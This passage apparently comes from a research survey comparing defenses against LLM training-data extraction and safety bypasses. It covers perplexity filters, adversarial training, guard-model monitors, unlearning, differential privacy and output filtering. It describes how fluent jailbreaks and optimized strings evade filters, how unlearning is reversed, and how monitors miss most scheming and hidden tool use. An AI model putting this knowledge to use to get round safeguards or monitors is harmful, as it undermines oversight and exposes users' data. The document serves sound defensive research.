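An overlap of 5 would favor separate causes. Rare forms could still be worse than common ones in both respects, but knowing that a form leaks memorized data would not help predict whether it weakens refusals. Chance alone would produce an overlap between 2 and 8 about 95% of the time, so an overlap of 7 would not be evidence of a link.

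The probability of an overlap of 18 arising by chance is below one in a billion, so it would be strong evidence that something connects the two failures. Rarity could hardly be the connection, however, because all 200 forms are equally rare and 148 of them cause neither failure. If low coverage were enough to trigger a shared internal change, most of the forms should behave alike. The researchers would have to look for another property that the 18 forms share.

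One such property, whether the model can read the form at all, might be uninteresting. Suppose the model can read only 60 of the 200 forms, and both failures occur only with those 60. If the failures were independent among them, the expected overlap would be 20 × 50 / 60, or about 17. An overlap of 18 would then be no evidence of any other common cause, so the test needs the harmless questions to show which forms the model can read. The researchers should also count closely related forms, such as ten variants of one encoding, as one family because their results are not independent.

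If the link survived these checks, the next step would be to give the 18 forms to the base model. If shared suppression explains the link, the forms should leak no more there than their common partners do. If they still leaked more, the cause would have to be pretraining or the model's design, as with the attention sinks that a repeated word creates. The researchers could also check whether a safety bypass in plain English makes the chat model output memorized text.

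## Fixes that widen training or screen unusual inputs

If poor coverage causes both failures, developers can either train models on more unusual inputs or screen those inputs out. Researchers have tried several versions of each fix but nearly always measured only safety, so even successful results seldom show whether the fix would also reduce leakage.

### Repairing the vocabulary

Glitch tokens are easiest to deal with before training. Most seem to come from a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training text, so Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer on text that resembles the model's training data. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can add to the count of a token pair, and training a small trial model to look for undertrained tokens before the full training run.

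The simplest way to repair a trained model is to delete the merge rules that produce glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues found that deleting them fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B. But it damaged so many normal tokens that glitch tokens' share of the vocabulary rose from 17.2% to 18.9% in Llama and from 11.9% to 12.7% in Qwen.

Their own method leaves the tokenizer alone and swaps individual glitch tokens afterwards. For each one, a program finds ways to spell the same text with normal tokens and tries the most promising on 12 short tasks. With the default settings, the score of a replacement is

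$$U=\frac{F}{12}-2\,\frac{B}{P}-0.02\,\frac{A}{8}$$

where $P$ is the number of tasks the model passed with the original token, $B$ the number of those it now fails, $F$ the number of failed tasks it now passes, and $A$ the number of tokens added. Suppose a model passed four tasks with the original token. A replacement that fixes six others, breaks one and adds two tokens scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005, or just below zero. The program rejects it, because a replacement has to score above 0.05 and then pass further tests.

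Other repairs change the model itself. GlitchProber corrects abnormal activations while the model runs, and GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues' earlier paper, edits the embeddings of glitch tokens. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) comes closer to retraining. It trains a small add-on to the model's later layers on glitch tokens paired with correct answers, and switches the add-on on only for prompts that contain a glitch token. Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on ten models.

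| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | A trained add-on | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens the model receives | 85.1% |

Fan and colleagues had reported a repair rate of 86.9% for GlitchCleaner. The two studies used different models. Fan and colleagues identified glitch tokens mainly by asking models to repeat them, while the later comparison by Tang and colleagues also required spelling and counting. Tang and colleagues were testing their own method against rival methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

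For prompts that contain glitch tokens, the other three methods also made replies safer, but they left between 8.8% and 21.2% of replies unsafe, compared with 6.1% for GlitchPatch. Few prompts contain these tokens, though. Even with the broad definition in Tang and colleagues, only 1.9% of questions in four standard benchmarks did, and the swaps changed whether the answer was correct for just 7 of the 489 questions they affected. Vocabulary repair also can't help with the stray characters that weakened refusals in Lin and colleagues, since many of those were very common tokens.

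None of these studies appears to have measured leakage of memorized text. There may be little to find, since nobody has documented a glitch token causing such leakage by itself.

### Rejecting or rewriting improbable prompts

A perplexity filter examines the whole prompt instead of single tokens. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two versions in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). One rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The other cuts the prompt into ten-token pieces and rejects it if any piece exceeds the threshold, so a long ordinary passage can't mask a short strange one. The researchers set the thresholds just high enough to let through every plainly worded harmful request in a standard set.

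Across five models, at most 1% of optimized prompts passed the first filter and none passed the second. When the search also optimized for low perplexity, its strings could nearly always pass the first filter, but only about 20% passed the second. Making the strings more predictable also made them less effective.

The two filters also rejected ordinary instructions, 6.3% and 8.9% of them on average. For one model, the second filter rejected 16%. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to turn away one user in ten, and suggest running further checks on high-perplexity inputs instead of rejecting them.

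They measured false alarms only on general instructions. Code could cause more of them, because it often contains keys, hashes and invented names that are hard to predict, and source files are long. Suppose each ten-token piece has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. Then a 100-token question would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a 2,000-token file about 18%.

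There is some evidence that screening by perplexity can wrongly flag safe conversations in less common languages. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) set a safety monitor to flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind, then tested it on safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The monitor flagged none of the translations by itself, but 10.9% when its score included perplexity. This puts an unequal burden on people who write in less common languages.

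The filter also misses bypasses written in fluent prose. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such prompts, most from public sources, and tested them against a perplexity filter with six models and five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 checks.

A defense can rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Jain and colleagues had a second model paraphrase each prompt before the main model saw it. In Vicuna 7B, this cut the success rate of harmful requests with optimized strings from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without the strings. But answers to ordinary instructions became about 10% worse. A good paraphrase also preserves the meaning of a bypass written in fluent language, and Pratap and colleagues found no benefit from rewriting. On average, their prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defense and 16.0% of the time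 with one that used paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites.

The success rate of attacks rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense that Pratap and colleagues tested with single prompts. They conclude that defenses sometimes make models less safe, but the increases could also come from variation between runs. The perplexity filter never flagged a prompt, so it can't have changed any answer, yet the measured rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 24% without the filter and 11% with it. That 13-point drop is almost as large as the biggest increase they attribute to a defense, which was 14 points, also on Phi-4.

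A third option is to split the prompt's tokens at random, which disrupts strings that depend on exact tokens. Jain and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate of optimized prompts on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Splitting made every prompt less familiar, so we would expect refusals to weaken slightly if safety training had low coverage of such inputs. Jain and colleagues suggest using random splits during fine-tuning as well, but did not test this.

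These studies did not measure leakage either. A perplexity filter would probably reject the random tokens that Ko and colleagues used to draw out training text. But it would let through a word repeated hundreds of times, which has close to the minimum perplexity, and the opening lines of a real document, which are ordinary prose. Those are two of the most effective known ways to extract memorized text, so perplexity filtering seems much better suited to one kind of safety failure than to leakage.

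### Adversarial training

Filters leave the model unchanged. Adversarial training instead looks for small changes to each training example that make the model fail, and trains the model to behave correctly despite them. Its objective combines a minimum and a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),y_i\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ the desired output, $f$ the model's early layers, $g$ its later layers, $\theta$ the parameters of both and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The inner step finds the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If the loss is 0.1 on the original example and 2.0 on its worst neighbor, ordinary training has little left to correct, but adversarial training still has the loss of 2.0 to reduce. Each example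 therefore improves coverage of nearby inputs.

The inner step is difficult for text because a token cannot change by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Searching for a single optimized prompt can take hours, so Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by people instead. This training reduced their model's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%. It hardly helped when optimized strings were attached to the requests, reducing compliance only from 96% to 95%.

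Latent adversarial training avoids the search for text by changing the model's hidden state:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\bigr)$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, hypothesize that a failure may be easier to produce by changing the model's hidden state than by finding the right input. Developers would then not have to guess which strange prompts people will try. Latent adversarial training suits the full version of the coverage claim especially well. If a single internal change causes both leakage and unsafe compliance, altering the hidden state might reproduce that change even when nobody knows which inputs trigger it.

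One of their experiments covers both failures. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and also planted eight trigger words, each paired with a nonsense text in 25 examples. They then trained the model further on desirable examples only, without the trigger words. During this stage they applied adversarial changes to the embeddings or to a hidden layer, or random changes to the hidden layer. They then measured the model's loss on the undesirable text and on the planted nonsense, where a higher loss means the model has forgotten more.

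They did this with two datasets. The table shows which form of adversarial training better balanced forgetting the unwanted text with still predicting desirable text.

| Dataset | Undesirable text | Planted nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Little difference | Hidden layer |
| BeaverTails | Hidden layer | Embeddings |

The same triggers gave opposite results in the two experiments. With BeaverTails, the method that was better at removing undesirable text was worse at removing the planted nonsense. With all three kinds of change, further training entrenched the nonsense in some runs.

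This is weak evidence against a single fix for both failures. Planted nonsense is a stand-in for memorized text, and the researchers measured loss, not how often the model reproduced the nonsense. They also did not test safety bypasses, and a model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. Still, if adversarial training repaired a shared fault, we would expect the two kinds of forgetting to occur together more consistently.

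### Whether robustness costs privacy

Adversarial training might strengthen a language model's refusals but also expose more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarially training image classifiers made it easier to tell which images had been in the training set. This may be because the training lowers the loss on each training image and on everything close to it, so the model can respond very differently to images near a training image than to images near an unseen one. Language models may not behave the same way.

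No one appears to have published a direct test in language models, and the result may differ there. Membership inference became easier, but it is not the same as extraction. Results from classifiers also don't always carry over to language models. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) notes that regularization, a family of techniques against overfitting, limits membership inference in traditional classifiers but does not prevent memorization in language models.

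The stage of training probably also matters. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), membership inference works poorly on pretraining data, because the dataset is enormous and the model sees each text few times. It works much better on fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller and often used for several passes. Adversarial training against bypasses would normally happen during fine-tuning, so any added risk would probably fall more on the examples used in that stage, which could include real users' conversations, than on the web pages that ChatGPT recited.

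Researchers could check this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on a set of conversations and another copy on the same conversations with adversarial changes. They would then compare how well membership inference and extraction work on the fine-tuning data, and separately on the pretraining data. If the adversarially trained copy refused more harmful requests but also leaked more data, the two failures would need different remedies, whatever their original cause.

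### Monitors that recognize unfamiliar conversations

Developers can have a second model read the main model's conversations and flag unsafe ones, without changing the main model. This guard model learns from labeled examples, so its training can have gaps. It may also share the main model's weaknesses, since Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens caused safety problems in moderation systems too.

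Commercial guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers may have trained them on nearly every known kind. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, from which they excluded seven kinds of failure, and then tested the models on those seven kinds. Pretraining already covers most of these failures, so the benchmark mainly tests gaps in safety training.

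They combined the guard model with two measures of how unusual a conversation is. One is perplexity, calculated with a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the guard model's internal activations $h$ with those for safe training conversations:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the safe activations, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. When the activation is a single number, the formula gives its distance from the average in standard deviations. If safe conversations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

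The final score is the guard model's score plus a weighted measure of unusualness. Feng and colleagues chose the weight using only familiar kinds of conversation, and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded it. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that the monitors caught when built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both measures |
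|---|---|---|
| Safety bypasses | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The paper reports that the average detection rate rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include an eighth set, made up of familiar unsafe conversations, 90.8% of which the guard model already caught. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. That gain is slightly larger, but the monitor still misses most unfamiliar failures.

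Still, adding a measure of input unusualness to a guard model was more effective than using a bigger guard model. In another model family, the best 1.5-billion-parameter combination of guard model and unusualness measure did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

The drop from 90.8% to 31.3% shows that gaps in safety data matter a lot, at least for monitors. But the guard model's training excluded all seven kinds of failure, and its success still ranged from 0% to 82.7%. So absence from the training data alone predicts performance poorly. How closely a new failure resembles familiar ones must matter too.

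Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. When the monitor's score included the Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 98.4% of the safe Swahili conversations. After Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili examples to the data used to compute the distance, that rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many unsafe conversations as before. Developers can reduce false alarms from a known source with a few examples, but they first have to notice the source, and 7.6% is still well above the 1% for familiar conversations.

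The benchmark doesn't test for leaked training data. A monitor of this kind might flag the gibberish that often follows a repeated word, but it could miss a recited news article or license because the text may look normal.

### Holding out whole families of input

All of these fixes can look better than they are if the test resembles the training. Lin and colleagues' retrained model, for example, resisted the extra space but not other punctuation. In Casper and colleagues' work on images, ordinary adversarial training often made a classifier more vulnerable to kinds of attack it had not trained on. The patch for the neurons behind attention sinks is similarly limited because it corrects only one known mechanism.

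A fair test therefore excludes from training an entire family of unusual inputs, such as all encodings or all odd splits. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests in each of six families. After training on five of them, it complies with 2% of new requests in those five and 35% in the sixth. The 35% rate shows that the model mostly learned five particular forms, which a test using only new examples from those five families would miss. Repeating the experiment with each family left out in turn would show whether the result depends on which one is excluded.

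Feng and colleagues ran this kind of test on their guard models. For each of the seven kinds of failure, they trained a model on the other six and tested it on the one left out. Some kinds are similar, and training on one form of deception about tools helped with the other. So they compared each model with a group of models that were each trained on only one of the other kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any model in the group flagged it. Training on six kinds together was clearly better for hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the others. They conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone.

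Varied training may help slightly more than these results suggest, because the comparison favored the group. Each of the group's six models could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model was limited to 1%.

Inputs should be grouped into families by how they work rather than by name. Two ciphers that replace letters belong in the same family, and so do a repeated word and a mixture of words that activates the same sink neurons. If one member of a family is in the training set and another is in the test set, the result will overstate how well the fix generalizes.

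For each held-out family of inputs, researchers should measure compliance with harmful requests, leakage of memorized text and refusals of harmless questions. Measuring harmless refusals would show whether a fix works by refusing everything unfamiliar. Holding out a family would also strengthen the test for a shared cause, in which researchers train a model only on refusals and then check for leakage. If leakage fell even in the held-out family, without a rise in refusals of harmless questions, it would be hard to argue that leakage and unsafe behavior have separate causes.

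## Fixes that remove or block the stored material

No prompt can extract a phone number that the model never stored. Developers can therefore target the material that unusual inputs might release, rather than the inputs themselves. They can keep material out of the model, remove it later, or block it before it reaches the user. These fixes could work whether or not the coverage claim is true, but researchers have seldom measured their effect on both leakage and unsafe compliance.

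### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text more readily, so many developers delete extra copies before training. The Pythia models show how much this helps, because Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes in both ordinary and deduplicated versions. From each model's output, they estimated how many distinct 50-token strings further sampling would extract.

| Model | Estimated memorized strings | Share of output memorized |
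|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.37 million | 0.453% |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 4.15 million | 0.578% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.76 million | 0.548% |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 6.76 million | 0.596% |

Deduplication lowered the estimated total of memorized text by 5% in the smaller model and made no difference in the larger one. The share of output that was memorized rose in both. Nasr and colleagues attribute the small effect to overly coarse deduplication. For example, a news article may appear on many websites with different headers and advertisements, and a program that compares whole documents may keep every copy.

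They do not know why the share rose. If both versions were trained on the same number of tokens, the one trained on deduplicated data went over each remaining document more often, which could explain the increase. The estimates are also rough, so a 5% difference may mean little. Nobody appears to have measured whether deduplication affects refusals, and there is no obvious reason it should.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

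Developers can also change the training itself so that the model never learns a complete passage. The goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, introduced, ignores the model's prediction for some tokens:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L}G_i\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of unmasked tokens. The model still reads masked tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each masked token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

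If a model gives every token of a memorized passage a probability of 99.9%, it will reproduce 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If training masked a third of the tokens and the model can guess each of those with a probability of 95%, the chance drops to about 1%. For a passage of only 50 tokens, the chance is still 41%. Predictable text can still pass the usual test of memorization, although the chance is far smaller where the masked tokens are hard to guess.

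The mask has to be the same every time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a number from the 13 preceding tokens and mask the next token if that number falls below a threshold. An article copied to another website then gets the same mask, except near its start. Masking protects short secrets less reliably. If training masks a quarter of all tokens, a four-token phone number has about a 32% chance ($0.75^4$) of containing no masked token.

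In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them with the normal loss and none when a quarter of the tokens were masked from the loss. Masking slows learning, but training on more text to make up for the masked tokens brought the loss on unseen text to a level similar to that of normal training. Membership inference still worked almost as well as it did without masking.

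The goldfish loss also works in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) measured overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 1. After 128 exposures, a normally trained 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, even though it masked only 2% of tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports scores of about 0.18 for open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the same as for books they had not trained on.

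The goldfish loss works best when used from the start of pretraining. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it to an existing 405-billion-parameter model during further training on Wikipedia text. Memorization was much lower than with normal training but still rose slightly, probably because the model had already learned the masked tokens during its original pretraining.

None of these studies measured refusals. The goldfish loss probably offers little protection against unsafe compliance, because it only prevents exact repetition and a harmful answer can do damage in any wording.

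### Differential privacy

The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee. Differential privacy does, because it limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let $A$ be a training procedure and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

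A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual training method calculates each record's effect on the parameters separately, scales down any effect above a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total.

Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the model would produce a phone number with a probability of one in a billion without a given record, training on that record can raise the probability to at most about 7.5 in a billion, because $e^2$ is about 7.4 and $\delta$ adds 0.1 in a billion.

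The guarantee weakens quickly for repeated text. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies, the exponent rises to 14 and the permitted factor to about 1.2 million. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a phone number that appears on many web pages.

Google ran the usual prefix test on VaultGemma with about a million training passages and found that it reproduced none of them, exactly or approximately. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison showed detectable memorization. But VaultGemma answered only 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B. Google estimates that VaultGemma's overall usefulness matches that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

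Differentially private training may also make models less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data and had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, the original articles supported 37.7% of its claims after normal fine-tuning, 33.8% with $\varepsilon$ at 16 and 31.6% with $\varepsilon$ at 8. The drop with $\varepsilon$ at 16 was not statistically significant. The private models made false statements where they had failed to learn rare facts, rather than leaving those facts out.

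Differential privacy is a poor defense against unsafe compliance because it is designed to hide what only one record contains while letting the model learn what many records share. The model can therefore still learn dangerous knowledge that appears in hundreds of documents, as well as how to write a threatening letter.

### How much a zero proves

VaultGemma's result was zero matches, and safety tests often report zero successful bypasses. What a zero is worth depends on the number of trials. Suppose a team makes 145 independent attempts at a bypass and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of that outcome is $(1-p)^{145}$. A two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals 0.025:

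$$(1-p)^{145}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/145}\approx 0.025$$

The test is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 2.5%. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. A one-sided bound, which puts the full 5% in one tail, gives an upper limit of 2.0%, close to the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of trials.

The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.7 in a million for VaultGemma, and 3.6% for the 100 Wikipedia articles in the goldfish test. Both limits apply only to the kind of prompt tested. For example, testing ChatGPT with ordinary prompts, however many, would not have revealed how much training text it recited after a repeated word.

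### Filtering the pretraining data

Removing documents before pretraining can in principle keep a model from learning either private details or dangerous instructions, since both come from documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them on biology questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to weapons.

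Their filter first searched for words on a blocklist. About 8% of documents contained at least two of these words, and a small classifier then decided which of those documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every document that the blocklist flagged.

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when judging each multiple-choice answer separately, and showed no clear loss of other abilities. They also resisted optimized prompts well. The filtered-out knowledge stayed largely absent through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most protections that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

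Fine-tuning could bring back memorized books because those models had stored them, whereas the filtered models had stored little for it to recover. The protection failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so a filtered model may still be able to answer if it can search the web.

A second classifier could look for personal details in the same pass over the data, but it would have to be more thorough than the first. If a filter misses 1% of the documents on a technical subject, the model probably learns that subject badly, but it can memorize a phone number from a single missed page. Removing some personal details can also change which others can be extracted, as *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found.

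Much harmful behavior needs no special knowledge. A model that can write persuasively and knows what people fear can write a blackmail letter, and no filter could remove those abilities without ruining the model. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models' safeguards were sometimes easier to bypass than those of unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. A model may need some familiarity with harmful behavior to recognize and avoid it.

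### Unlearning

Retraining a large model to remove one document is very expensive. Unlearning is meant to get the same result by adjusting the finished model, usually by making the unwanted text less probable while preserving performance on other text. Researchers have tested it on both news articles and hazardous knowledge, though rarely in the same experiment. Few other remedies have been tested on both kinds of material.

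Unlearned material often comes back. Optimized prompts may have recovered some of it in the Harry Potter experiment. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can also restore it, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless and contains none of the deleted text. A model retrained without the deleted text should not recover it this way, so the recovery suggests that unlearning hid the text without removing it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in which related data strengthens the parts of the model that still hold the knowledge, but it covers only knowledge added by fine-tuning, not by pretraining.

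Quantization, which stores parameters with fewer digits to save memory, can also undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49. Both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place, so the change disappears. As *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out, quantization requires no special prompt or further training, and people routinely quantize models for other reasons.

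Newer methods resist quantization better. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* kept memorization of news and books low after 4-bit quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) improved resistance by changing only about 0.1% of the parameters, and *KUDA* (2026) improved resistance for hazardous knowledge. But a method that resists quantization may still fail against fine-tuning or optimized prompts.

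Model activations also suggest that unlearning is shallow. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning and found that they hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers and diverged only near the output. Similar activations do not prove that the knowledge is still there, but together with the reversals they make shared suppression more plausible. Unlearning seems to add further suppression, which later changes to the model can remove.

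### Steering the model away from recitation

Steering corrects a model's hidden state while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, apply the correction only where the model seems to be reciting. They find these places by comparing the model with one that had less exposure to the same text. Both models can predict the "is" after "Alice's phone number", but only the more exposed model can predict the digits.

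From these comparisons they calculate a direction $u$ that detects recitation and a direction $v$ that counteracts it. During generation, the hidden state $h$ changes only if the detector exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$h'=h-\beta\,(u\cdot h)\,v\qquad\text{if } |u\cdot h|>\tau$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. In Pythia 6.9B, the correction reduced the share of test sequences the model reproduced exactly from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.2, a large loss of quality.

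Steering worked less well on personal data when the training set repeated each record more often. When a model had trained on three copies of each record, steering cut reproduction from 77% to 1%, but the model's usefulness score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. A model trained on eight copies still reproduced 84% of the records with steering. The researchers report no test of refusals. Steering could conceivably weaken them, since refusals are often stock phrases too, so a developer should measure refusals before and after applying it.

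### Combining two fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune models on small sets of confidential documents. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against extraction of such data, with less loss of quality than differential privacy usually causes. The method splits the documents into two halves, fine-tunes a model on each, and lets the combined system favor only tokens that both models support. A secret that appears in only one half is unfamiliar to the other model, so the combined system should not favor it.

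The simplest version takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next token is a digit in a number that only one of the models memorized. That model gives the right digit a probability of 91% and each of the other nine digits 1%, while the other model gives every digit 10%. The lower values are 10% for the right digit and 1% for each of the others, so after rescaling, the right digit still has a probability of 53%.

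Memorizing one digit lowered the probabilities of all the others, so Segal and colleagues first divide each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities over all tokens. The memorizing model's values become 58 for the memorized digit and 0.64 for each of the others, while the other model's values are all 1. Taking the lower of the two values for each digit and rescaling now gives the right digit only 15%, close to the 10% of a pure guess. The system also keeps only the roughly ten most important changes that each model learned in fine-tuning and takes the remaining values from the original model.

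In a test with invented names and ten-digit identity numbers, an attacker recovered 73% of the numbers from an unprotected model and fewer than 0.1% from the protected system. The protected system was no less accurate on new text, but the unprotected model had trained on only half the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the system loses against a single model trained on all of it.

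The guarantee also assumes that no secret appears in both halves, which is hard to ensure when documents quote each other. It does not cover pretraining data, and it does not limit harmful abilities, which both models inherit from the same original model.

### Checking the output

The last place to intervene is between the model and the user. A check here covers every answer, whether the prompt was a repeated word, a Base64 string or a polite question, so it doesn't need to recognize strange inputs. It can deal with both memorized data and unsafe behavior, but it needs a different test for each.

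A leakage filter looks up the answer in an index of the training data and blocks long exact matches, which requires no understanding of the text. A harm classifier instead classifies the answer by what it could be used for. The filter would block a recited software license, which the classifier would allow, but it would miss newly written instructions for fraud, which the classifier would block.

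The lookup misses near-copies. If a model changes one word in every 40, no run of 50 matching words remains. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that the filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, missed copies in a different style, sometimes when nobody was trying to evade it. A user who sees that an output was blocked also learns that the text is in the index.

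A language model used as a filter can catch paraphrases, but it needs a way to identify what is private. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a filter built on GPT-5.6 removed personal details from AI agents' answers, which reduced disclosures but increased refusals on ordinary tasks. The details came from users' earlier sessions, and the filter was told which information each answer could include. A filter for training data often couldn't distinguish a private phone number from a shop's.

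Harm classifiers make bypasses harder but don't stop them all, because the classifiers' own training has gaps. Output checks also protect only models that run on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those checks, so removing material before training matters most for open models.

### The remedies compared

The table covers these fixes and those that widen training or screen inputs. The figures show what each fix can do, but they can't show which is best because they come from different models and tests.

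| Remedy | Leakage of memorized text | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary repair | No measurement | Unsafe replies to prompts with glitch tokens fell from 23.4% to 6.1% |
| Perplexity filter | No measurement; would miss repeated words and real opening lines | Stopped at least 99% of ordinary optimized prompts, but no fluent ones |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | No measurement | Success of optimized prompts fell from 79% to 5%; no benefit against fluent ones |
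| Random token splits | No measurement | Success of optimized prompts fell from 79% to 52%; compliance with plain requests rose |
| Adversarial training | Mixed results on planted nonsense text | Almost no benefit against optimized prompts when trained on human-written ones |
| Monitor with unusualness measures | No measurement; recited text can look normal | Caught 70% of bypasses, up from 46% |
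| Deduplication | Estimated total fell by 0% to 5%; share of output rose | No measurement; little effect likely |
| Goldfish loss | Memorized articles fell from 84 to 0 out of 100 | No measurement; little effect likely |
| Differential privacy | No matches in about a million passages | No measurement; shared knowledge remains |
| Pretraining filter | Should prevent leakage of whatever it removes | Removes specialized knowledge, but not the willingness to comply |
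| Unlearning | Reduces recall, but often reversibly | Reduces hazardous knowledge; other harmful behavior remains |
| Steering | Exact recall fell from 89% to 7%, at a cost in quality | No measurement |
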